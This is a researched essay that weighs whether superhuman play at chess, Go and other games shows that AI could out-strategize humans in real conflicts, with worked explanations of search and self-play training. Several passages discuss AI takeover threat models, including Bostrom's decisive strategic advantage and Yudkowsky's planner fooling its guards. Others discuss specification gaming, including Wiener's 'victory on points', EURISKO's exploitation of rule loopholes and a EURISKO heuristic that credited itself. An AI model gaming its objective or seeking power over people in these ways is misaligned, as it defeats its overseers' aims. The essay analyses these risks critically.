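# Does superhuman game play show that AI could out-strategize humans in the real world?

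## The argument from games and what it assumes

Computer programs now beat the best human players at most of the classic games of strategy. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in 2016. Programs for poker, the war game StarCraft II and Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, followed. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached a high human level at Diplomacy, where players bargain over alliances. All of these are specialist systems, built for one game or one narrow task.

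Some writers on AI risk take this record as a warning. If a machine can out-think Lee Sedol at Go, perhaps a more advanced one could out-think generals, ministers and chief executives. Others reply that Go is a strange place to look for evidence about ministers. The two camps are often arguing about different steps, so it helps to write the steps down:

1. AI has surpassed the best humans at games of strategy.
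2. The skill that wins these games is of the kind that wins real conflicts.
3. AI can acquire that skill in real conflicts too.
4. Enough of that skill brings strategic advantage.

Strategic advantage means a lasting ability to get one's way against opponents who resist. It is decisive if no coalition of those opponents can undo it. The games in premise 1 are bounded games, in which known rules determine the legal moves, when the game ends and who wins. The conflicts in the other premises are open-ended because the possible actions, the participants and what counts as success can all change during the conflict.

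Each premise can fail independently of the others. The claim about games is best supported for chess and Go. Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that even the best humans cannot meaningfully compete with software running on an ordinary laptop. Superhuman play does not have to be perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn but that Stockfish, a leading chess program, scores as winning. Stockfish is still rated about 3700, while the human record is 2882. The evidence from video games is less clear. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) recount how an early StarCraft II program beat professionals while viewing the whole map at once, then lost a live match after its developers made it move a camera as people must. They conclude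 that no completely fair comparison exists. This is a serious problem for measuring intelligence but a smaller one here, because an unfair advantage such as faster reflexes would still count in a real conflict.

Even if the game results are beyond dispute, they could demonstrate the wrong skill for the real world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of powers, which separates "strategizing" (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition) from social manipulation, hacking and technology research, among others. A new weapon or a general who changes sides may decide a war, and Go doesn't exercise the ability to invent weapons or win over generals. However, Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats mental simulation and pattern recognition as major parts of expertise in general. If that is right, game players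 and generals use at least some of the same abilities.

People most often confuse the last two premises, which concern whether AI can learn the skill outside games and how much of an advantage the skill would give. Even if the training problem were solved, the second question would remain open. Barak and Edelman grant, for the sake of argument, that someone builds an AI able to plan over years, but they doubt its plans would beat those of humans with good AI tools, because they expect diminishing returns to better strategy. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* likewise makes decisive advantage a separate premise in its reconstruction of Bostrom's case, and Lawfare treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as a separate open question. It is also possible that a flawless adviser on trade wars would be worth a fortune to a finance ministry, but that nobody would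 know how to train one.

### The terms, on a board of nine squares

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show how these systems learn. X moves first, and only 5,478 different positions can arise.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. Here it could be a long list: in this position, take the centre; in that one, block the left column. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the system to increase, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One simple method keeps a table with a value V for every position, an estimate of the reward to come. After each move the program nudges the value of the earlier position, s, towards that of the next one, s′:

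V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α is a small number. If it is 0.1, a position's value rises from 0 to 0.1 when it leads to a position with value 1. Over thousands of games, these updates spread the final results back through the table to the opening moves, and the policy becomes "move to the position with the highest value".

The practice games can come from *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself, without needing human examples. In noughts and crosses, the copies eventually draw, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Practice games also require a *simulator*, a program that returns the result of any action and that its user can restart at will. For noughts and crosses, a few lines of code can place a mark and check the eight rows, columns and diagonals for three in a row.

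*Search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. Suppose X opens in the top-left corner and O answers in the top-middle square. X can now find a win by search. Taking the bottom-left corner forces O to block the left column, and then taking the centre threatens both diagonals, only one of which O can block. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the result used to judge it. Here, O's mistake on move two leads to a loss on move seven, so the horizon is five moves.

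Long horizons make learning hard. Barak and Edelman point out that if each step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching an informative result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a one-in-ten risk per step, a learner gets through nine steps about 39% of the time and gets through a hundred steps about once in 38,000 attempts.

In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly. Minimax, the standard search method, picks the move with the best worst-case outcome, so it rates all nine equally. But against a fallible person, a corner opening is better than an edge opening, because seven of O's eight possible replies to a corner lose, compared with four for an edge. The teaching page *Tic-Tac-Toe* describes this inability to exploit a weaker opponent's mistakes as the weakness of minimax.

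*Transfer* means using a skill learned in one task to do a different one. In Number Scrabble, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the game is identical to noughts and crosses, so a finished table of noughts-and-crosses moves can be used to play it perfectly once someone relabels the squares. The same table has no entries for a four-by-four board. Transfer is "far" when the tasks have little in common, such as playing noughts and crosses and setting steel tariffs.

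### A Go match and a trade dispute

Sceptics of the argument say that games have three features that real conflict lacks. The rules specify in advance who may act and what each of them may do. The objective is fixed, so there is one measure of success throughout. And a computer can easily simulate the game millions of times, from any point.

Enthusiasts for the method have a fairly similar list. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2024) looks for problems with a massive space of combinations, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The notable difference is that data can replace a simulator. In a later conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says the objective in games is winning or maximising the score.

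In a Go match, two players take turns placing a stone or passing, and nobody else may touch the board. A tariff dispute between two governments might also begin with two participants, their trade ministers. But importers could then reroute their goods through a third country, a court could strike down half the tariffs, and an election could replace one of the ministers with someone who has different goals.

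Go ends with a count, and the higher count wins, but a trade dispute between two governments has no agreed measure of winning. Winning might mean a smaller deficit, jobs in a marginal constituency, or a concession on an unrelated matter such as a military base. Both governments may sincerely claim victory.

Players can also replay a game from an earlier position. A student of Go can put the stones back to move 60 and try different continuations repeatedly. Barak and Edelman single out this ability to reset a position as one reason self-taught chess programs succeeded, and note that it is not available in the real world. A government that imposed a tariff in March cannot return to February to see what a quota would have done. It can withdraw the tariff, but by then its rival has learned something about the government.

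### Three readings of "transfer"

People who say that success at games will or will not transfer may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is quite different.

People who make this argument may mean that the same program would work elsewhere. That claim is weak for specialist systems. Canaan and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected that AlphaGo's successors could not handle variations of their own games without further training. A table of moves for noughts and crosses has the same limitation, since it would fail on a bigger board. General language models already attempt many tasks, so they need to be judged on separate evidence.

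A more promising reading is that the same training method works elsewhere. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random moves, learned by self-play, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero took the approach to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Hassabis goes further and calls the underlying method (learn a model of the environment, then use it to guide a search towards an objective) "a very general solution". His main example outside games is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which started from about 170,000 known structures. AlphaFold is impressive, but proteins do not adapt to defeat predictions as human opponents can, so its success is much stronger evidence about science than about conflict.

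David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, discusses the limits of game-playing agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). He and Sutton list the games that agents have mastered through self-play, then concede that such agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They think the method can still make the jump. Future agents would learn over months or years from real events, with rewards drawn from measurable quantities such as profit or exam results, and users would adjust the mixture. This is a reasonable answer to the missing objective, but it helps less with the missing simulator. An agent can learn a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, as they suggest, but in a dispute the model must also predict people who are trying to be unpredictable. The essay sets out a research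 programme, and its case for open-ended conflict is still a forecast.

The remaining reading treats the game results as a measure of human skill, and concludes that humans are far from the ceiling of strategic ability. It doesn't require the program or the method to carry over to the real world. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophe, relies on this reading. It argues that AlphaZero passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of self-play, so nobody should expect general AI to stop at the human level.

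How much greater intelligence can help a player varies from game to game. At noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can already play perfectly, so no opponent can beat her. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders stresses how familiar superhuman chess looks, since AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that chess is most of the way towards noughts and crosses, and that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in richer, less understood domains. As an example, he wrote that modern Russia could easily defeat the Earth of the 11th century. Another commenter thought it at least as likely that intelligence reaches diminishing returns sooner in complicated domains, and asked how 200 people would fare with modern knowledge but no modern equipment. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's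 example, which combines modern knowledge with modern weapons. His general point gets some support from Go, a larger game than chess, where programs overturned opening ideas that experts had trusted. But two board games are too few to establish a trend, and neither is open-ended.

### Skill against material

Even if AI could become far more skilled than humans, that would not show how much the extra skill helps against opponents who start with an advantage. Chess "odds" games, in which the stronger player begins with pieces missing, are a crude test of this. Sanders estimated that AlphaZero's rating would fall from about 3500 to about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster would easily beat it. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish when it started without its queen and found that it could not reliably beat a modest amateur.

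Both results depended on a program poorly suited to playing at a disadvantage. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that Stockfish plays as though its opponent will answer perfectly, so it sets few traps when it is behind. This is the same problem as in the corner-opening example. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela, to play at odds against fallible humans. One commenter quoted a March 2025 estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds bots, that in fast games without its queen, Leela should lose to a typical player rated 2400 and beat one rated 2300. That is about 800 points above Sanders's figure.

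With smaller handicaps, Leela beats nearly everyone in fast games. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a fast-play rating above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

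So skill can make up for a great deal of material, more than informed people expected. But this handicap operates within strict rules. Leela's opponents cannot bring extra pieces, call in an ally or unplug the computer, and Leela cannot hide or gather resources in secret, as a clever but weak party to a real conflict probably would. Kaufman also expects Leela's results to fall with every minute added to the clock, and people in a trade dispute have months to think. On the other hand, chess makes the faster side wait its turn, a restriction absent from most real rivalries.

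## 1950–2014: chess machines as models of war planning

The idea that chess programs might lead to war-planning programs is about as old as chess programming. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained how a general-purpose computer could play a reasonably good game. He thought the chess problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with more significant problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that could follow, including machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages, orchestrating a melody and "making strategic decisions in simplified military operations".

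### What Shannon expected to carry over

Shannon expected chess programming to carry over to other problems as a way of using computers, which until then had mostly done arithmetic by fixed procedures. Knowledge specific to chess, such as the value of a bishop, is no use to a general. The problems on his list deal with things other than numbers, and solving them takes general principles and a good deal of trial and error. Their answers range from good to bad instead of being simply right or wrong, so a machine that designed good electrical filters would satisfy him even if better filters were possible.

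Shannon's chess program has two main parts, a formula that scores any position and a minimax search. The formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total. In his small example of the search, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The program needs the scoring formula because it cannot search to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position, and a machine that checked a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years.

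Planning a battle this way would require a list of the legal moves, a routine that works out the position after each one, and a formula to score that position. The rules of chess supply the first two, and generations of strong players had already suggested numbers for the formula. A staff officer planning a river crossing would have to invent all three, including a formula that assigns a value to a bridge.

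Shannon's first reason for starting with chess is that the problem is "sharply defined", both in the allowed moves and in the goal of checkmate. Chess is also easy to simulate. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), his version for *Scientific American*, describes a routine that lets the computer make a move "mentally" without carrying it out. He also noted that chess players see everything that has happened, unlike players of Kriegspiel, a variant that hides the opponent's pieces. His military example therefore depends on the operation being "simplified", and he doesn't explain how to simplify an operation without removing whatever would have decided it.

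### Victory on points

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his program was that it could not learn from its mistakes. By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a draughts (checkers) program that learned by adjusting the weights in its scoring formula. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) reports that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such programs could beat their programmers. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener added that Samuel was not an expert player and was able to win again after a little more practice.

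Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought it quite likely that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. Its builders would therefore have to train it on a war game, as armies already train their officers. Wiener wrote that if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices national survival.

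Wiener thought people could write an objective down, and that the machine would then pursue exactly what they had written. This differs from the usual complaint that real conflict has no fixed objective. He said that war and business resemble games, and that people may formalise them with definite rules. A learning machine needs only an objective test of success. There is no successful policy to learn without one, as in the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. But a machine given a careless objective can achieve it in a way nobody wanted, so an army that wants to survive its own victory has to include survival in the definition of victory. Such a machine is like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

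Wiener expected people to get the definition wrong. War games had always lagged behind real war, and nobody had the experience of a two-sided atomic war needed to correct them. He also suspected that armed forces and missile companies would prefer to assume that a country could survive one. His only evidence was fables and a draughts program, but his argument doesn't need much, because it is little more than the claim that a machine built to raise a score will raise it. The harm depends on how far the score differs from what people want and whether they can intervene in time. Wiener doubted they could, since the machine might act faster than its operators could follow.

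Wiener also doubted that good commanders play as minimax does. He pointed out that Nelson drove the continental fleets off the seas by counting on their inexperience. Had Nelson assumed a perfect enemy, he would have faced a long and possibly losing campaign. Wiener proposed studying the opponent's record, which works as long as the opponent doesn't notice and change. His earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings* contrasts such opponents with nature, which never changes its policy to frustrate the physicist.

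### Ninety-six ships

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped design. He had never played the game before. Its rules filled more than a hundred pages and gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships.

According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), most of the battles were tactically trivial, and the designs of the two fleets decided them. So the program searched over fleets rather than battle moves. A ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour, agility, fuel and weapons, each with roughly ten possible values. That allows about 10^50 designs for a single ship, far too many to try in turn, and a fleet could contain up to 100 distinct ships.

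EURISKO started with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, changed it at random, and ran simulated battles between the versions. It then compared the winner with the loser and proposed rules of thumb that would have favoured the winner, such as "more armour is better". It tested those rules on recorded or new battles and used the ones that passed to guide later changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the total at about 10,000 simulated battles.

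Lenat did much of the work himself. He added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage and the other parts of the game, and supplied the first fleet. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he read the results, deleted rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from Lenat, and some later readers suspect that his share was larger.

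Most of the other entrants brought about twenty big ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet and had arrived at a similar one. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5, leaving it with 81 ships against 15. After the fourth exchange it had 46 ships and the enemy had one.

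Some of the designs exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that no normal enemy could hit. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would in effect start again. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

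Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found unrealistic loopholes that the game's designers hadn't foreseen, and that perhaps little of what it found applied to real naval design. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players were borrowing ideas that work in real life. If knowledge of real fleets was a handicap in this game, then success in it is a poor guide to success with real fleets, which weakens the win as evidence of general strategic skill.

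Lenat wanted to win the tournament and did, so this wasn't quite the victory on points that Wiener feared. But a navy that used the same search and the same rulebook to choose real ships would have ordered vessels with 101 sailors. A mishap inside the program is closer to Wiener's fear. Each concept in EURISKO had a number for its worth, and Johnson describes a new rule of thumb whose worth kept rising. Lenat found that the rule did nothing useful. It searched for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

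The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. That would have been too little time in the first year, but some of EURISKO's more general rules of thumb still worked, especially one that favoured nearly extreme designs. Lenat won again, this time with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the first fleet. This was a modest kind of transfer, from one edition of a rulebook to the next, and it still required the organisers to publish the new rules in advance. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983, so he stayed away. EURISKO's simulations did not include the organisers' power to cancel the contest.

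### Deep Blue

Wiener reported in 1964 that his chess-playing friends expected machines to reach master strength within ten to twenty-five years. In May 1997, thirty-three years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It had lost to him the year before.

Deep Blue used a recognisable version of Shannon's method. It combined a minimax search with a scoring formula, which IBM's engineers tuned with help from grandmasters, and its special chips examined around 200 million positions per second. Shannon had called even one million per second "very optimistic". He calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at that speed. Deep Blue could examine a billion positions in about five seconds.

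Most observers concluded little about strategy in general from Deep Blue's win in 1997. Deep Blue could not play draughts or plan a military campaign, and its scoring formula applied only to chess. Its great advantage was speed, which helps most when a program can list the legal moves and calculate exactly what each one does. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Shannon had worried in 1950 that his own approach relied too much on "brute force". He also predicted that a skilful chess machine would make people either accept that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking, and after Deep Blue's win many people narrowed it.

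Deep Blue revealed almost nothing about generals. But experts had believed that top-level chess required a kind of judgement that calculation could not replace, and Deep Blue showed that fast enough calculation could. This is a reason to be wary of confident claims about which human skills machines cannot match, though it doesn't show that machines can plan a war.

### Bostrom's comparison with other animals

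When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the argument from games still rested on little more than a champion chess program. Bostrom listed strategizing as one of several separate "superpowers" and argued for its importance by comparing humans with other animals. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises the argument, humans came to dominate the planet because mental faculties slightly better than those of other animals let them pass on culture more effectively, so substantially greater intelligence should bring extreme power. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom thinks the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way.

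He also argued that an AI with one strong skill could use it to gain others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and builds its own social skills. If an AI could gain strategic skill this way, it would not need a war game to practise on or a record of past wars to learn from.

Bostrom's claim avoids the objection to Deep Blue because it concerns a system that can improve its own abilities, not a specialist program. It supports the last two premises of the argument from games (that AI can acquire strategic skill in real conflicts, and that enough of it brings strategic advantage) without relying on games. But the rise of humans is a single case, and it isn't clear what it is an example of. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom's claim in a review of the book. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion asked why human dominance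 should be attributed to general intelligence, when narrower improvements in storing and communicating information might have caused it. If they did, human dominance is an achievement of large groups over many generations, and it offers less support for the idea that one very clever planner could defeat everyone else. Gorillas also had no way to study human plans or borrow human tools, whereas Barak and Edelman expect people facing an advanced AI to have capable AI tools of their own.

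## 2016–2018: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the objection from closed worlds

Shannon's method needs a formula that scores a position, and nobody could write a good one for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, describes Go as too subtle for any scientist to find rules of thumb that worked. Brute force didn't work either, because a game of about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves at each, allows roughly 10^360 possible games, compared with Shannon's 10^120 for chess. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo to judge which moves deserve attention and who is ahead. This makes it better evidence about strategy than Deep Blue, because AlphaGo's judgement came from a training method that people could try on other problems.

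### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained AlphaGo. They started with a neural network, a very large formula whose parameters are adjusted during training to fit examples. They trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it did with 57% accuracy. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

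A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on many positions from each human game, it memorised how the games had ended, so they instead trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games. AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to search and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. The network that imitated humans guided the search better than the stronger self-play version, presumably because human choices are more varied. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A stronger version played Lee Sedol the following March.

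Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) while the match was still going on. Professionals analysing the first two games had thought Lee was doing well and that the game turned later, but Yudkowsky suspected Lee had been losing all along. AlphaGo gets the same reward for winning by half a point as by fifty, so it will give up visible territory to make a narrow win more certain, and the professionals were judging the games by territory. Yudkowsky thought a contest with any much better planner would be like this. People would fail to predict its moves, fail to see their point afterwards, and perhaps not know they were losing until the end.

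Yudkowsky granted that Go is "much less rich than the real world" and has rigid laws that people fully understand. As in his reply to Sanders about chess, he thought a richer domain would favour the better mind even more, because it should hold bigger surprises. For example, someone in the 11th century would dismiss the design of an air conditioner as nonsense, not knowing how pressure and heat are related. He thought a machine might find such tricks in a poorly understood domain such as the brain of a person guarding it.

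Then Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo made some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note that this at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that the stage at which machines are superhuman but still beatable might last longer than he had expected. (Amateurs later beat much stronger Go programs by finding bugs of this kind.)

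His air conditioner example has another problem, which does not depend on game four. A Go program can find a strange move and check it by playing it out, because it has the rules. Modern engineers rely on centuries of experiments with heat to know that an air conditioner will work. Where nobody fully knows the rules, there may well be more surprising moves to find, but a machine would also have more trouble finding them and telling the good ones from the nonsense. We can't tell from Go which of these effects is larger.

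### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the network's parameters, which start at random values. The output p lists a probability for each possible move. The output v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

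The network's first choice is often poor, so the program searches before it moves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through repeated trips down from the current position. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 of these trips, called simulations, for every move in training. At each position s on the way down, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

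- Q(s,a) is the average estimated result of the simulations that have gone through move a so far.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all moves b from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves and c is 1. The search has tried move A 84 times, with an average of 0.54, and move B 16 times, with an average of 0.53. The network gave A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The square root of 100 tries is 10, so A scores 0.54 + 0.8 × 10/85, or about 0.63, and B scores 0.53 + 0.2 × 10/17, or about 0.65. The search tries B next, although A has the better average, because it has tried B much less often. With more tries, the second term shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the averages.

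When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program includes that estimate in the averages for all the moves that led there, then starts the next simulation from the current position in the game. After 1,600 simulations it has a list π of search probabilities, which reflect how often it tried each move. Early in a training game it picks its move at random according to π, for variety, and later it plays the move it tried most often.

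The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. If the network estimated v = 0.2 for a player who lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. If the search assigned 90% to one of two moves and the network assigned 50% to each, this term is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 once the network also assigns that move 90%. The last term discourages extreme parameter values that would fit old games too closely. In it, k is a small constant and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters.

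The method works because search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to immediately choose the move that search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves, which become the next training examples.

### Where the rules, the result and the simulator come in

These steps rely on all three conditions that sceptics say real conflict lacks. The closed rules determine which moves are available at every point in the tree and when a game is over. The fixed objective is z, the final result of a game, and everything the network learns about winning comes from these results, directly or through the search. The simulator is used most heavily, because each step down the tree needs the exact position that follows a move. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 150-move game would require 240,000 simulations.

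Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. It includes the exact rules, the scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that Go is unchanged if you rotate the board. Human players stop when they agree that the borders are settled, and the usual scoring methods are not well defined before then. Random early play produces many unsettled boards, so before AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from nothing, the researchers had to adopt a version of the rules that can score any board.

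The simulator also matters after training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 scored 3,144. So the network was nearly as strong as that version when it played its first choice of move, and the rest of its strength came from looking ahead with exact rules. A strategist that made excellent choices without a simulator might still be formidable, but AlphaGo Zero learned to make such choices by training with one.

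### Results and the number of games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. It beat that version 100–0 after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day and beat it. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for longer then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

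AlphaZero dropped the parts that were specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after nine hours of chess training, it played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28 and drawing the rest. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller test of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

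| Program | What it started with | Self-play games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Rules and human games | 100 million or more | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Rules | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the 2016 version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Rules | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | Rules | 44 million (2017 run) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |

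AlphaZero is good evidence that the method transfers from one board game to another. The skill itself didn't have to transfer, because the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each game. People also supplied the rules and the idea of tree search each time. Canaan and colleagues object to calling these programs blank slates, because the programs could not have worked out either of these for themselves, as humans can.

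### 4.9 million campaigns

AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games every second. Suppose instead that each game were a real campaign lasting a year, such as a trade dispute, an election or a small war. At 150 moves per game, a government ministry would make one decision every two or three days, which is a reasonable pace.

If each campaign took a year, running 4.9 million of them one after another would take 4.9 million years, and running a thousand at a time would take 4,900 years. Finishing within a decade would require running 490,000 at once, and at a modest $10 million each, all 4.9 million would cost $49 trillion. These figures don't include the search, which ran more than a trillion simulations over the whole training run. Those simulations relied on the game's exact rules, and a real campaign has no exact rules to simulate it with.

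Better engineering helps, but not nearly enough. Eric Jang, who has rebuilt a strong Go program with modern tools, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that by 2020 an open-source project called KataGo had cut the computing needed for a very strong self-taught program about fortyfold. If the number of games fell by as much, more than 120,000 campaigns would remain. A person needs fewer games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) puts Lee Sedol's lifetime total at around 50,000, but at one campaign a year, that much practice would still take 50,000 years.

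The number of real-world trials an AI can learn from depends heavily on how long each one takes. If a trial takes an hour and a firm can run 10,000 at once, 4.9 million trials take about 20 days. An online shop testing prices or adverts could do something like that. The objection that AI can't run enough trials is therefore very strong for wars, fairly strong for trade policy and quite weak for some parts of business.

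### The objection in 2017 and 2018

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early and unusually precise version of the objection in his 2017 essay *AlphaGo, in context*. He listed seven features that make Go convenient for a learning program. The rules involve no chance, both players see everything, and players choose from a definite set of separate moves. A program can simulate the game perfectly, and each game lasts only about 200 moves. The result is clear and quick to obtain, so a program can win and lose millions of times. Large collections of human games were also available to start from.

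AlphaGo Zero did without the last item on the list, human game records, within months, and poker programs were already coping with hidden cards. But some items are harder to remove than others, so this progress doesn't show that engineers will eventually remove them all, as a critic of the sceptics could argue. AlphaGo Zero still needed millions of games with quick, clear results.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported similar doubts from several researchers. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" and doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily. He attributed much of the difficulty to specifying the objective, a problem Wiener had also raised. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. Tay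 began posting racist insults, which engaged people very well, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

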